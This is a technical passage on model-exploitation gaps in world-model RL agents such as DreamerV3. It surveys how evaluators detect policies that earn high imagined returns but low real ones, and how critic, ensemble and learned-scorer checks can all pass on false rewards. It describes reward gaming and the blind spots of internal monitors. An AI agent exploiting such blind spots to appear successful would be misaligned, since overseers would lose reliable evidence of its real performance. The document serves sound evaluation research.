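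The formula counts a prediction error only to the extent that it changes the later return. Zhu and colleagues show that a model can assign all its probability to the wrong next states and still give the correct value for every policy. They also show that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values.

Shmueli and Shperberg estimated these terms in a simulated battle between two groups of eight soldiers, where the cost is mainly the number of allied units lost. Over 14 steps, the model predicted a discounted cost of 0.73, while the real cost was 1.08. The head that predicts cost was nearly unbiased on recorded states, with an average error below 1% of the real cost. However, the critic's estimate of future cost was lower from prior states than from posterior states, by 0.063 per step on average, in all three training runs. This bias in the dynamics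 is in the same direction as the gap, which suggests that the dynamics cause the gap.

However, the estimates do not add up to the gap. Over 14 steps they total about 0.83, more than twice the measured difference of 0.35, probably because they use the critic's value, which includes returns beyond the 14 steps. For a simulated two-legged robot, the estimated terms added up to only 0.002, while the gap was 0.020 and varied widely between runs. The identity is exact only when every term comes from the same real runs and uses the model's own imagined returns.

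If the learned dynamics cause the gap, collecting more data may close it only slowly. Timor and colleagues trained networks to imitate a synthetic environment and found that the reward error fell in proportion to $N^{-0.96}$ and the dynamics error in proportion to $N^{-0.11}$, where N is the number of samples. At those rates, ten times as much data would cut the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by about 22%. The exact rates depend on the environment and the networks, and predicting one reward is easier than predicting a whole state.

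Even an exact split of the gap by step can spread one serious model error over many steps as small contributions. In the maze with a wall that the model treats as open, the imagined return is 0.86, but the real dot pushes against the wall forever. After each failed push, the model predicts that the next one will succeed, so the predicted return falls by only one step's discount, or 1%. With an endless horizon, the first push accounts for about 0.009 of the gap, and it takes 69 pushes to account for half of it.

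### Locating the error in time and state space

The difference between predicted and real reward at a single step k splits in the same way:

$$\hat r(\hat s_k)-r_k=\big[\hat r(\hat s_k)-\hat r(s_k)\big]+\big[\hat r(s_k)-r_k\big]$$

In this formula, $\hat s_k$ is the imagined state after k steps without correction, and $s_k$ is the posterior state. The first bracket compares the reward head's predictions on $\hat s_k$ and $s_k$, and the second measures the reward head's error on $s_k$. Plotting the average of each bracket against k shows whether the gap at each step comes from wrong states or from the reward head. The mistake that caused the gap may have happened much earlier, since a robot can misplace its foot several steps before it falls and loses reward.

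Grouping the start states can show where in the environment the model fails. If one maze start in ten leads through the badly modelled wall, the gap is 0.86 for those starts and zero for the rest, but the average over all starts is only 0.086. The groups should come from information available at the start, such as the dot's position or the number of similar states in the training data.

Sorting the starts by their measured gaps is riskier because some of the largest gaps will be large only by chance. The evaluator can avoid this selection effect by choosing the starts with one set of rollouts and measuring their gaps with another.

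Ariq and Ahmad's identity allows a similar grouping over all the states that the policy visits. Let $p_g$ be the discounted share of real time that the policy spends in region g, and let $e_g$ be the average one-step error there, counting both the reward error and the effect of a wrong next state on later return. The gap is then

$$\Delta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_g p_g\,e_g$$

With γ = 0.997, a region visited 2% of the time with an average error of 0.5 adds 3.3 to the gap. The remaining 98% adds only 0.3 if its average error is 0.001. A rarely visited region can therefore cause most of the gap while barely affecting the average prediction error over all states.

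### A delayed 16-step comparison

An agent can also compare predictions with outcomes while it is running. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, do this with DreamerV3. At every time step, the trained agent imagines the next 16 steps and stores the predicted observations and rewards. Once those steps have passed in reality, it computes the average absolute errors:

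$$e_{\text{obs},t}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}|,\qquad e_{\text{rew},t}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}|\hat r_{t+i}-r_{t+i}|$$

Here x is the observation and r is the reward. For images, the absolute difference between the predicted and real pixels gives an error map:

$$E_{\text{img},t}=|\hat I_t-I_t|$$

Domberg and Schildbach tested whether these errors rise when something unexpected happens:

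| System | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walker | Gravity rises by 50% | The walker keeps falling, and both errors rise |
| Simulated robot arm | The elbow's gear ratio triples | The observation error rises from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the reward error rises sharply |
| Simulated lunar lander | A force pushes it sideways | The error map shows where the real and predicted positions differ |
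| Simulated quadcopter | A sudden force hits it | The observation error rises from below 0.25 to above 0.5, and the reward error rises slightly |
| Real quadcopter | A blow from a broomstick | The observation error peaks, but the reward error falls slightly |

Individual measurements could be more informative than the average. With the faulty elbow, the largest mismatch was in the elbow's own rotation speed, while the wrist's speed hardly changed. Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes did not stand out from noise in the overall error but were visible in individual measurements. They warn that a prediction error does not identify its cause or measure safety. They illustrate the method with individual runs and do not report how often it misses a change or raises a false alarm.

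This detector needs changes before it can help find exploitation. Keeping the sign of the reward error and adding discounting would turn it into a 16-step return gap without the critic. It is also meant to detect changes after training, but a policy can exploit its model in an environment that has not changed. The error may then be high from the start, with no sudden rise.

### Which transitions lower the return?

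Recorded episodes alone cannot always show what caused a loss. Zhu and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a world model and earns c points less than the best possible policy. Its planning method might have lost those points even with a perfect model, or errors in the model might have caused the loss. They construct a set of environments that differ only in what untried actions would do. These environments produce identical episodes, but the planning method's share of the loss varies between them. Any estimate of that share must have an average error of at least c/2 in one of the environments, so separating the two causes requires an intervention.

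*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) introduced such a method. It takes a real trajectory with a disappointing return, replaces the real transitions and rewards at a chosen set of time steps with the world model's, and lets the policy continue from there. If the return rises, the differences between the model and the real environment at those steps contributed to the shortfall.

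Testing one step at a time does not divide the blame correctly when steps interact. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures of language-model agents, gives the case of two steps that cause a failure only in combination. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so a one-at-a-time test blames each for all of it. The Shapley value gives each step half. Li and colleagues use this rule, which can be written to match the sign of the return gap as

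$$\phi_t=\sum_{Z\not\ni t}\frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[Y(Z\cup\{t\})-Y(Z)\big]$$

T is the number of steps, Z is a set of steps that does not include t, and Y(Z) is the return when the model's transitions replace the real ones at the steps in Z. The values $\phi_t$ add up to the total change in return from replacing every step.

A trajectory of T steps has $2^T$ possible sets of steps, so the method searches from coarse to fine. It divides the trajectory into two blocks, estimates each block's contribution to the gap, discards any block that contributes almost nothing, and divides the remaining blocks again.

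In the main example, a trained agent plays the video game Pong. The normal game stands in for the world model, and the agent wins 21 points there. In the version representing the real environment, the screen sometimes goes black for a step, and the agent's score falls to 15. Most of the blackouts have no effect, and the method traced the whole loss to two of them, at steps 536 and 1,311. (The number of blackouts is given as fifteen in one place in the paper and ten in another.) The first loss of points became visible only at about step 600, so comparing rewards step by step would have pointed to the wrong moment.

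The method needed 156 replays for Pong trajectories of 3,000 steps. A version without the coarse-to-fine search averaged 4,200 replays on 300-step trajectories and mostly failed on longer ones, even with 5,000 replays. Li and colleagues also recovered the full loss in a platform game with reversed rewards or gusts of wind, and in a simple grid world with up to a million steps.

The search relies on several assumptions:

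- Only a few steps affect the return, and the others have no effect.
- The contribution of a block is close to the sum of its steps' contributions.
- All the important differences push the return in the same direction. Otherwise, a harmful and a helpful difference in one block could cancel, and the search would discard both.
- The current state and action contain everything needed to predict what happens next, with no hidden common causes.

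The replays follow a rule from *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which applied the same idea to an agent's actions. A replay reuses the recorded outcomes as long as it matches the recorded states and actions, and samples new outcomes once it diverges. This rule assumes random influences at different steps are independent.

Li and colleagues compared simulators with each other, not with a learned world model. Simulators can save and restore an exact state. A physical robot cannot return to the middle of an earlier run, and a Dreamer model predicts latent states that an evaluator cannot simply load into a simulator.

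The first assumption also fails in the maze. If the dot pushes against the wall 50 times, replacing any one push with the model's prediction lets it pass through the wall and reach the goal. Without discounting, and with enough time left to reach the goal, each push is assigned a fiftieth of the gap. The search cannot narrow the gap down to a few steps, but grouping the errors by position would show that they occur at the wall.

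## What do decoded imagined trajectories show?

Decoding an imagined rollout turns its latent states back into images, which can show how a policy gets a higher return in imagination than in the real environment. The images are most informative when compared with a real run of the same actions. The exploit may not be visible in them, however, because the actor and critic take the latent state as input rather than the decoded image.

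### The paired decoding procedure

Imagination does not use the decoder, so an evaluator has to apply it afterwards to saved rollouts:

1. Rank the rollouts by return gap and take the largest, plus a random sample of the others.
2. Decode every latent state, and save the actions, predicted rewards and critic's values.
3. Put the simulator in the same start state, execute the same actions, and record each real image and reward.
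4. Feed the real images to the encoder and decode the resulting posterior states.
5. Line up the real images, their reconstructions and the imagined images step by step, with the predicted and real rewards underneath.

The random sample shows which flaws appear in every rollout, so that the gap is not blamed on them. The reconstructions separate the decoder's mistakes from those of the dynamics. If a monster is missing from both the reconstruction and the imagined image, the dynamics did not remove it.

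In the maze with a wall that the model treats as open, the result would look like this:

| Step | Real image and reconstruction | Imagined image | Predicted reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dot touches the wall | Dot touches the wall | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Dot touches the wall | Dot is past the wall | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | Dot touches the wall | Dot reaches the goal | 1 | 0 |

The rewards first differ at step 15, but the images show that the prediction went wrong at step 6.

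Where the environment involves chance, two sequences can differ without any model error, so each start needs several runs. *Rollback* (2026), which trains robot policies in a world model, applies a similar test in the other direction. It replays the recorded actions of eight failed real attempts to extract a block, running each sequence five times in the model. The reward model classified none of the 40 replays as successful. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the world model had also trained on those episodes. If only the eight episodes count as independent, the result is still consistent with a false-success rate of up to about 31%.

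On a physical robot, the evaluator can instead record what happens while the robot acts on imagined states. Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, did this with a small drone and a DreamerV3-style world model. The policy repeatedly flew on real sensor data for 2.5 seconds, then on the model's predictions alone for 5 seconds while the depth camera kept recording. The average squared error of the imagined depth images rose from 0.030 in the first half-second to 0.048 at the end of the longest intervals, then fell once real data returned. The drone reached its goal without a collision.

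### What to look for

| Sign | Example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible event | The dot passes through a wall | Dynamics |
| Vanished object | An obstacle fades from the road | Dynamics or decoder |
| False success | A missed grasp appears to lift the object | Dynamics |
| Reward without a visible cause | The predicted reward jumps while the scene stays the same | Reward head, or information missing from the image |
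| Ignored actions | The scene unfolds the same way whatever the agent does | Dynamics |

The best-known impossible event comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent, which could move so that a fireball vanished as it formed. In some rollouts, its movements stopped the monsters from firing at all. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller reads the recurrent network's hidden state, which replaces the game engine's memory in imagined rollouts. The controller could therefore learn movements that steer that state away from producing fireballs. Survival time alone would not have distinguished this from skilled dodging.

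But a visible flaw does not always matter. The same model often shows the wrong number of monsters, yet the best controller trained in it did well in the real game. So the evaluator has to check whether the predicted reward depends on the flaw.

False success is harder to spot because the imagined image looks correct. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a video model, warns of transitions that look plausible but are physically wrong, and *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other video models showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Contact between objects is worth checking because, in the generated videos of *RoboWorld* (2026), scenes are typically stable until the robot touches an object, which may then fall apart or change shape.

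*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies such errors in a 350-million-parameter model that largely follows Dreamer 4's design. Hansen and Wang define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality. In Pong, for example, the ball can teleport back into play after a point. A model can also ignore the agent's actions and generate a likely video instead. This can't be detected from a single rollout, so they shuffle the actions between sequences and measure how much the prediction error changes. If it barely changes, the model is not using the actions.

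Thousands of rollouts take too long for a person to watch, but automated viewers make mistakes. *RoboWorld* scores its videos with GPT-4o, a model that interprets images and text. GPT-4o identified some of the distorted objects, but it also gave success or near-success scores to some videos in which almost nothing had changed. An evaluator who relied on these scores could attribute GPT-4o's errors to the world model.

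### Dreamer 4's decoded rollouts

Hafner and colleagues decode some of the imagined rollouts used to train Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. The decoded images show the agent breaking blocks, using tools and operating crafting tables, so the model has learned many of the mechanics the task requires. They do not show whether the agent would have earned the predicted rewards, because there is no real run of the same actions to compare them with.

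The researchers also had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall and riding a boat, starting from a single image. The player completed 14 of them, but only five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis generated large structures that nobody had built. An actor trained to build walls inside Oasis could therefore collect the reward for a finished wall after placing only a few blocks.

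Dreamer 4 has a smaller weakness of this kind. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, and what an agent can craft depends on what it holds. The human test might not reveal whether an actor could exploit these errors, because a person tries to play the game normally, while training pushes an actor towards anything that raises the predicted return.

In 1,000 real episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. One would need to compare these rates with the same policy's success rates in imagination to reveal any gap.

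### Errors that precede imagination

Some decoded images are wrong before the model has imagined anything. Chen and colleagues show an example from the maze task, in which the agent had trained only on another agent's data. The decoded image shows the ball faintly near the goal, but the ball is actually far away, in an area the model had barely learned.

This image comes from step 84 of a real test episode. The encoder was receiving real images at the time, so the error was in the model's interpretation of its current input, not in its imagination. Chen and colleagues suggest that such errors lead the policy to choose bad actions. They present this single image as an illustration and do not measure how often the errors occur.

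Hansen and Wang describe the same problem with unfamiliar mazes. The encoder and decoder can put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data instead. Every rollout then starts in the wrong maze, so even a perfect dynamics model would predict the wrong return.

The reconstructions in the paired procedure can expose these errors. Comparing imagined states with posterior states misses an error if both contain it. Checking whether a latent state looks familiar can also fail. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to flag unfamiliar inputs to the policy, but it sometimes gave little warning in parts of the maze that were new to the agent. They suggest that the encoder may have mapped the new scene to a familiar latent state.

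### How an image can hide the exploit

The decoder trains only on posterior states, so it has learned to draw only ordinary scenes and may render a strange prior state as one. It can also produce a garbled image of a state for which the reward head predicts the correct reward.

Hansen and Wang's first check for hallucination decodes a predicted latent state $\hat z$, encodes the resulting image, and measures how far the result is from the original:

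$$u_r=\big\lVert \hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\big\rVert$$

A large value suggests that the image does not represent the state well. Fast motion also raises the value, so it is divided by the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next. Across 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, the adjusted value tracked the rollouts' actual error. A small value is less informative for a single rollout, because a familiar scene that is wrong for the situation could pass through the round trip unchanged.

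The image may also leave out what the actor is exploiting. Two latent states s and s′ can produce almost the same image while the critic gives them different values:

$$\mathrm{Decode}(s')\approx\mathrm{Decode}(s),\qquad v(s')>v(s)$$

The critic's value for a state can be correct even when the decoded image doesn't explain it. If the agent picked up a key ten steps ago, its memory should raise the value of a locked door even though the key is no longer visible. But an actor can learn to reach states that the critic overrates, and the decoded rollout would still look normal.

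An evaluator can test for this by re-encoding the decoded images in order, together with the original actions, and applying the reward head and critic to the new states. If the predicted return drops sharply, the original prediction depended on information missing from the images. Some of the drop may come from blurry images, so the evaluator can decode and re-encode real rollouts in the same way as a baseline.

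#### Small objects

A decoded image can look sharp and still be wrong about the object that matters most. Suppose a fireball covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 greyscale image and differs from the background by half the brightness range. Erasing it adds as much squared error as shifting every pixel by 1.6% of the range, which a viewer would hardly notice. Training that minimizes this error therefore does little to preserve the fireball.

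*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on five control tasks with very small objects. In one, the ball that the agent has to catch in a cup is a twelfth of its usual size. The R2-Dreamer agent, which does not learn by reconstructing images, did much better than DreamerV3 on these tasks and about the same on standard ones. This supports the concern about small objects, but the experiment compares scores and does not test whether the objects disappear from decoded rollouts.

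Overall measures of image quality have the same weakness. *HaWMPO* (2026) compares generated video clips with recordings of the same actions on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. The image quality measure rates how good an image looks, so a clean image of the wrong outcome can score well. Zanatta and colleagues found that two common measures can give conflicting results. When the walls are in the right places but all the distances are off, the pixel error is high even though the structure of the image is nearly correct.

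A world model that decodes better images does not necessarily produce a better policy. Zanatta and colleagues trained four world models. The one with the best reconstructions across environments produced a policy that succeeded in 67% of 200 simulated flights through an unfamiliar layout, while another model's policy succeeded in 72% of 200. The difference could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the model with the best reconstructions had the best policy.

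### An obstacle that fades from the latent state

A probe extracts one fact from the latent state without using the decoder, and it can target the object that matters. Kwon and colleagues, for example, trained a small obstacle classifier for an agent that drives in the CARLA simulator. The agent plans by comparing imagined rollouts, so a plan that hits an obstacle will look safe if the obstacle fades from the rollout.

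The researchers trained the probe on posterior states jointly with the world model, which encouraged the latent state to represent obstacles. They then collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. Starting when the car encountered the obstacle, they had the model imagine 15 steps under the agent's planned actions and applied the same probe to the imagined states.

| Latent state | AUC | Average difference in probe output |
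|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| After 5 | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| After 10 | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| After 15 | 0.707 | 2.11 |

An AUC of 0.5 would be chance. The last column shows the difference between the probe's average scores for the two groups, and this difference fell by 57%. With 100 sequences in each group, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The overall fall in AUC is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret separately.

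The fall may occur because the dynamics lose the information about the obstacle, or because they keep it in a form that the probe, trained only on posterior states, cannot read. Almost half of the fall happens at the first imagined step, when the probe first receives a prior state. Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed mismatch between prior and posterior states would cause one drop and no further decline. But the mismatch could grow as the imagined states drift further from the training data.

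Training a new probe on imagined states would help settle the question. Kwon and colleagues could not do this because they had no labels showing whether an obstacle should still be ahead at each imagined step. Executing the imagined actions in the simulator, as in the paired procedure, would provide those labels.

The agent avoided no obstacles when it relied on its world model. It avoided all 28 when the simulator supplied their coordinates, but that version also had other aids, such as preset steering manoeuvres, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fading signal. The spread among five predictors was not a useful warning sign, because it distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones no better than chance (AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15).

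These results come from one trained world model on a few fixed routes with stationary obstacles, so they do not show how common the problem is in other agents. The study also does not measure the gap between imagined and realized returns.

### Physical-state decoders and agents without image decoders

Another option is to decode the latent state into physical quantities, such as joint angles, and compare them with the simulator's values. Small parts of the scene then count as much as large ones. Berger and colleagues added such a decoder to Dreamer agents with a negligible effect on the agents' scores. Its predictions largely agreed with the decoded images, so a quirk of either decoder is less likely to explain what the images show. But both decoders learn from posterior states, so they could make the same mistake on an unusual prior state.

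Some agents have no image decoder. R2-Dreamer trains its latent state to match the encoder's summary of the current image, which makes its training 1.59 times as fast as that of Morihira and colleagues' own version of DreamerV3. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares R2-Dreamer with NE-Dreamer, which predicts the encoder's summary of the next image.

An evaluator can train a decoder for such an agent afterwards, using recorded images and their latent states, while keeping the world model fixed. If an object is missing from a decoded image, the latent state may not contain it, or the new decoder may have failed to learn it. A simpler method is to find the recorded image whose latent state is closest to the imagined one. This always produces a realistic image, so it cannot show an impossible event within a single frame, but a sudden jump between frames would still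 be visible.

Some checks don't need images of the imagined states. *MEND* (2026) looks for hallucinated predictions directly in latent space and identifies which parts of the state are suspicious. It also points out that a predicted state can be possible in general but wrong for the action the agent took, so an evaluator must check the state and action together.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests whether a model ranks an expert's next actions above random ones. With five-step rollouts, the rankings were reliable only five to ten steps ahead, but the robot tasks took 16 to 53 steps. This kind of test measures whether the predictions are good enough for choosing actions, which realistic decoded images cannot show.

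## How can shared errors in the critic and reward head hide exploitation?

The critic and the reward head can agree and both be wrong, because both use the same latent states as input and the critic learns largely from the reward head's predictions. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the policy would earn the imagined return in the environment. Comparing imagined returns with rewards from the environment usually exposes the error, but this can fail, for example if the evaluator scores the real episodes with the same networks.

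### How one error reaches both networks

In DreamerV3, the reward head and the critic both take the latent state (h, z) as input. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts a latent state in which the task is finished, both networks receive the same wrong input. The critic also trains on λ-returns, which contain the reward head's predictions, so it learns to include any false reward in its value estimates.

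Real data may not correct these shared errors, because a reward function can be right in every real state and still be wrong in states that only the model produces, as in Talvitie's Shooter example.

Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialized reward head and critic can predict large false rewards at the start of training, which delays learning. DreamerV3 therefore initializes the output weights of both networks to zero, but this doesn't prevent false rewards that develop later.

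### A false state that pays forever

Suppose a world model contains a false state in which the reward head predicts a reward of 1 at every step. The dynamics keep the agent there, and the continuation head never predicts an end. The real environment pays nothing. With γ = 0.9, a critic that has fully learned from imagined rollouts satisfies

$$v = 1 + 0.9\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 10$$

A 15-step rollout with bootstrapping gives the same number:

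$$\sum_{k=0}^{14} 0.9^k + 0.9^{15}\times 10 = 7.94 + 2.06 = 10$$

The result is 10 for every rollout length, so the λ-return, which averages over lengths, is also 10. The checks that an evaluator could run inside the agent all pass:

| Check | Values compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's training error | Critic's value and λ-return | 10 and 10 |
| Rollout length | Returns after 1, 5 and 15 steps, with bootstrapping | 10, 10 and 10 |
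| Stability of the critic | Critic and its slowly updated copy | 10 and 10 |
| Repeated imagination | Average returns of two large sets of rollouts | 10 and 10 |
| Real reward | Imagined and realized return | 10 and 0 |

Timor and colleagues prove that random reward errors with a mean of zero do not bias a Reinforce update, and that the noise they add shrinks as the number of imagined rollouts grows. But a systematic reward error that changes with the policy biases the update no matter how many rollouts the agent averages.

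Training can remove the signs of the problem. If the critic's value for the false state starts at 0, the 15-step return is 7.94, and the two clearly differ. As the critic learns, both rise to 10 and the difference disappears.

DreamerV3's critic also trains on recorded sequences with real rewards, but the effect may be small. Suppose that every state in a long recording has a real reward of 0, and that the actor can enter the false state from any of them in one imagined step. Each recorded state then has an imagined return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. DreamerV3 uses these imagined returns as value estimates along the recording. With λ = 0.95, the critic's target far from the end of the recording settles at

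$$R = 0.9\,(0.05\times 9 + 0.95\,R), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R \approx 2.8$$

The recorded zeros lower the target only from 9 to 2.8. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, they would lower it by only about 6%. The replay loss also has less weight than the imagined one, and it never trains the critic on a false state that is missing from the recordings. A lasting conflict between the two targets would still be a useful warning, because one of them contains real rewards.

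### Model-value inconsistency

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, turn the comparison of rollout lengths into a measure of uncertainty. The agent estimates the value of one state several times, using the model for k steps and the critic after that:

$$\hat v^{\,k}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\,\hat r_i+\gamma^k\,v(\hat s_k)\Big]$$

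The estimate comes from the critic alone at k = 0 and depends more on the predicted rewards and states as k grows. The inconsistency is the standard deviation of the estimates for k = 0, 1, …, n. A perfect model and a perfect critic give the same value at every k, so a large spread means that at least one of them is wrong. Unlike an ensemble, the method needs no extra networks.

The inconsistency measure can detect unfamiliar situations. Filos and colleagues tested it on five video games with Muesli, an agent that learns a model and a value function. Inconsistency was low on the game levels used in training and higher on new levels. It fell on the new levels as the number of training levels increased.

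Inconsistency can also guide exploration. One variant of a walking task set every reward below half the maximum to zero. Dreamer scored 80 ± 50 over three runs. A version that used the model to plan scored 210 ± 60, and adding a bonus for inconsistency raised this to 330 ± 70.

But low inconsistency doesn't show that the predictions are right. Suppose the critic starts at 0 in the false state and the evaluator uses k = 0 to 5. The estimates are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.1, so the inconsistency, measured by their standard deviation, is 1.4. Once the critic has learned the false reward, every estimate is 10 and the inconsistency is 0, even though the critic's error has grown from 0 to 10.

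Filos and colleagues acknowledge that "degenerate but self-consistent solutions" are possible and argue that training the model and the critic on real data avoids them. Muesli has some of this protection because it trains its value estimates for different k towards different targets from real experience. The first Dreamer has less because it trains its critic only on imagined rollouts, which, as Filos and colleagues note, makes the critic consistent with the model.

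A high inconsistency is also ambiguous, because either the model or the critic could be wrong. If the reward of 1 per step were real and the critic had not yet learned it, the standard deviation would still be 1.4.

### Errors that look familiar

Ensemble disagreement is a common alternative. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues train several small networks to predict the encoder's next output. Their agent flags an imagined state if the predictions differ more than usual for that step of the rollout, and it discards rollouts with too many flagged states. On a simulated driving task, the agent scored 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. It also used disagreement to guide exploration, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding rollouts.

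Such a filter works only if disagreement stays high when a rollout goes wrong. Berger and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a cheetah-like body, hopping on one leg and running on two legs. They trained Dreamer agents with five random seeds per task, for a million environment steps each. They ran the experiment with both continuous and categorical latent states, the latter as in DreamerV3.

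Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the researchers measured disagreement as the spread of their predictions. For each training run, they selected the ten start states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state, for a total of 500 rollouts per task in each group. To measure the physical error, they decoded the imagined body positions and compared them with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

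| Start states | Disagreement during the rollout | Physical error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (lowest disagreement) | Stays low | Grows |
| Unfamiliar (highest disagreement) | Starts high and quickly falls to the familiar level | Grows |

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined states drift towards regions that the training data cover well, even when the real body would go elsewhere. The networks agree in those regions because they were trained on many similar states. In two-dimensional plots, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the paths of familiar ones. On a similar running task, rollouts from unfamiliar starts instead became unstable with a model that predicts physical states directly, and the model's disagreement stayed high.

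The evidence for the attractor is limited. The plots show selected rollouts from the best training run on each task, and Berger and colleagues call the results observations, not definitive findings. Part of the fall in disagreement may be a selection effect. The unfamiliar starts had the highest disagreement of all the candidates, so later states would probably have had less even without an attractor. The familiar starts do not have this problem, and physical error also grew there without a matching rise in disagreement.

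The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions happen to be those of successful behaviour, since all four tasks give frequent rewards for doing well. They plot the average overestimate at each step but do not state its size in the text. Part of the overestimate may come from replaying fixed actions in the simulator, as explained earlier.

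The internal checks could all miss this error. Suppose a walker stumbles and falls over in reality, but in imagination it drifts back to a normal running gait. The reward head correctly predicts a high reward for running, and the critic's and ensemble's predictions agree with it. A filter like Liu and colleagues' might flag the first few states of the rollout, but it would keep the rollout if the later states looked familiar.

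This gap can arise without any search for the model's weaknesses. The imagined walker would recover from a stumble under any policy, even one never trained in the model. If the recordings had mostly shown falls, the same drift could have made the model underestimate returns. Berger and colleagues tested only policies trained in the models, so their results do not separate the model's bias from the effect of optimization. Also testing a reference policy trained elsewhere would help separate the two.

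The bias can still lead to exploitation later. If a careless gait and a careful one both recover in imagination, training does little to steer the actor toward the careful one. Berger and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from how these models learn latent states. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it. Measuring real rewards would still reveal the overestimate.

### When the comparison with real episodes fails

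#### The same scorer on both sides

Games and simulators provide the true reward, but a physical robot usually needs someone or something to judge whether it succeeded. *Dream to Remember* (2026) rewards imagined states using a small success classifier applied to the output of the world model's encoder. If an evaluator used the same classifier on real episodes, the classifier's mistakes would affect both the imagined and realized returns.

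Suppose a robot succeeds in 40% of real attempts, and the classifier accepts all of the successes and half of the failures. The measured real success rate is then 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%. If the imagined success rate is also 70%, the measured gap is zero, but the true gap is 30 percentage points. Similarly, scoring real episodes with the reward head measures only the dynamics term of the three-term split.

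*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows how misleading a learned scorer can be. The researchers trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that interprets images and text. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The researchers could see this because the simulator also recorded whether the agent succeeded. Scoring the final policy with the vision-language model would have made the training look successful.

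The remedy is to use the environment's own reward wherever one exists, and otherwise a separate scorer. A separate scorer helps only to the extent that its mistakes are different. If two scorers each accept a share p of failures, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same failure with probability

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the critic and reward head are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong at once 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, 12% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and 20% if their mistakes are identical. Scorers that share an encoder, training data or a pretrained network are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

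People can catch errors that specialized models miss. *RoboReward* (2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed to judge robots' progress. The model gave a perfect score of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, but only 2 to an attempt in which the robot successfully opened a drawer. Having people score a random sample of real episodes would show how often such errors occur.

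Making a scorer stricter reduces false successes but can make it miss more real ones. The reward model in *VLAW* accepted too many failures when it answered yes or no directly. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced this error. But the direct answers had already missed 7 of 22 real successes, and a stricter rule will usually miss more. If the evaluator applies the stricter rule only to the real episodes, the missed successes will make the return gap look larger than it is.

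#### A misread real state

The encoder can also make a false return look real. In the maze image from Chen and colleagues described above, the agent's posterior state placed the ball near the goal when it was far away. A reward head that reads such a state might predict the reward for reaching the goal. An imagined rollout from that state starts with the same mistake, so the two returns can agree.

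To avoid this, the evaluator should record the reward before it passes through any part of the agent. In a simulator, this means saving the reward the environment returns. On a robot, a separate sensor, such as a switch that registers whether a drawer is open, could provide the result.

#### Errors that cancel

A small average gap can also hide large errors with opposite signs. If the reward head adds 12 points to the imagined return and the critic removes 12, the gap is zero. The errors may cancel only for the current policy. As the actor moves towards states with false rewards, the reward head's error can grow while the critic's shrinks.

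Errors can also cancel across tasks. *DreamTrue* compares success rates in generated videos with those in a conventional simulator for 24 combinations of task, difficulty and robot policy. People judged the videos, and the simulator supplied the true results. The world model overestimated success by 0.42 percentage points on average, but the average absolute error was 7.08 points.

The test used 240 action sequences. If each combination had ten sequences, the two averages imply nine successes too many in some combinations and eight too few in others. Errors could also have cancelled within a combination, so more than 17 outcomes may have been wrong.

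An evaluator should therefore report the average absolute gap along with the signed one, and split each gap by component. The absolute gap needs a baseline because noise does not cancel out when absolute values are averaged. Even with a perfect model, normally distributed noise with a standard error of 5 points in each measured gap would produce an average absolute gap of about 4 points.

#### Errors beyond the measured horizon

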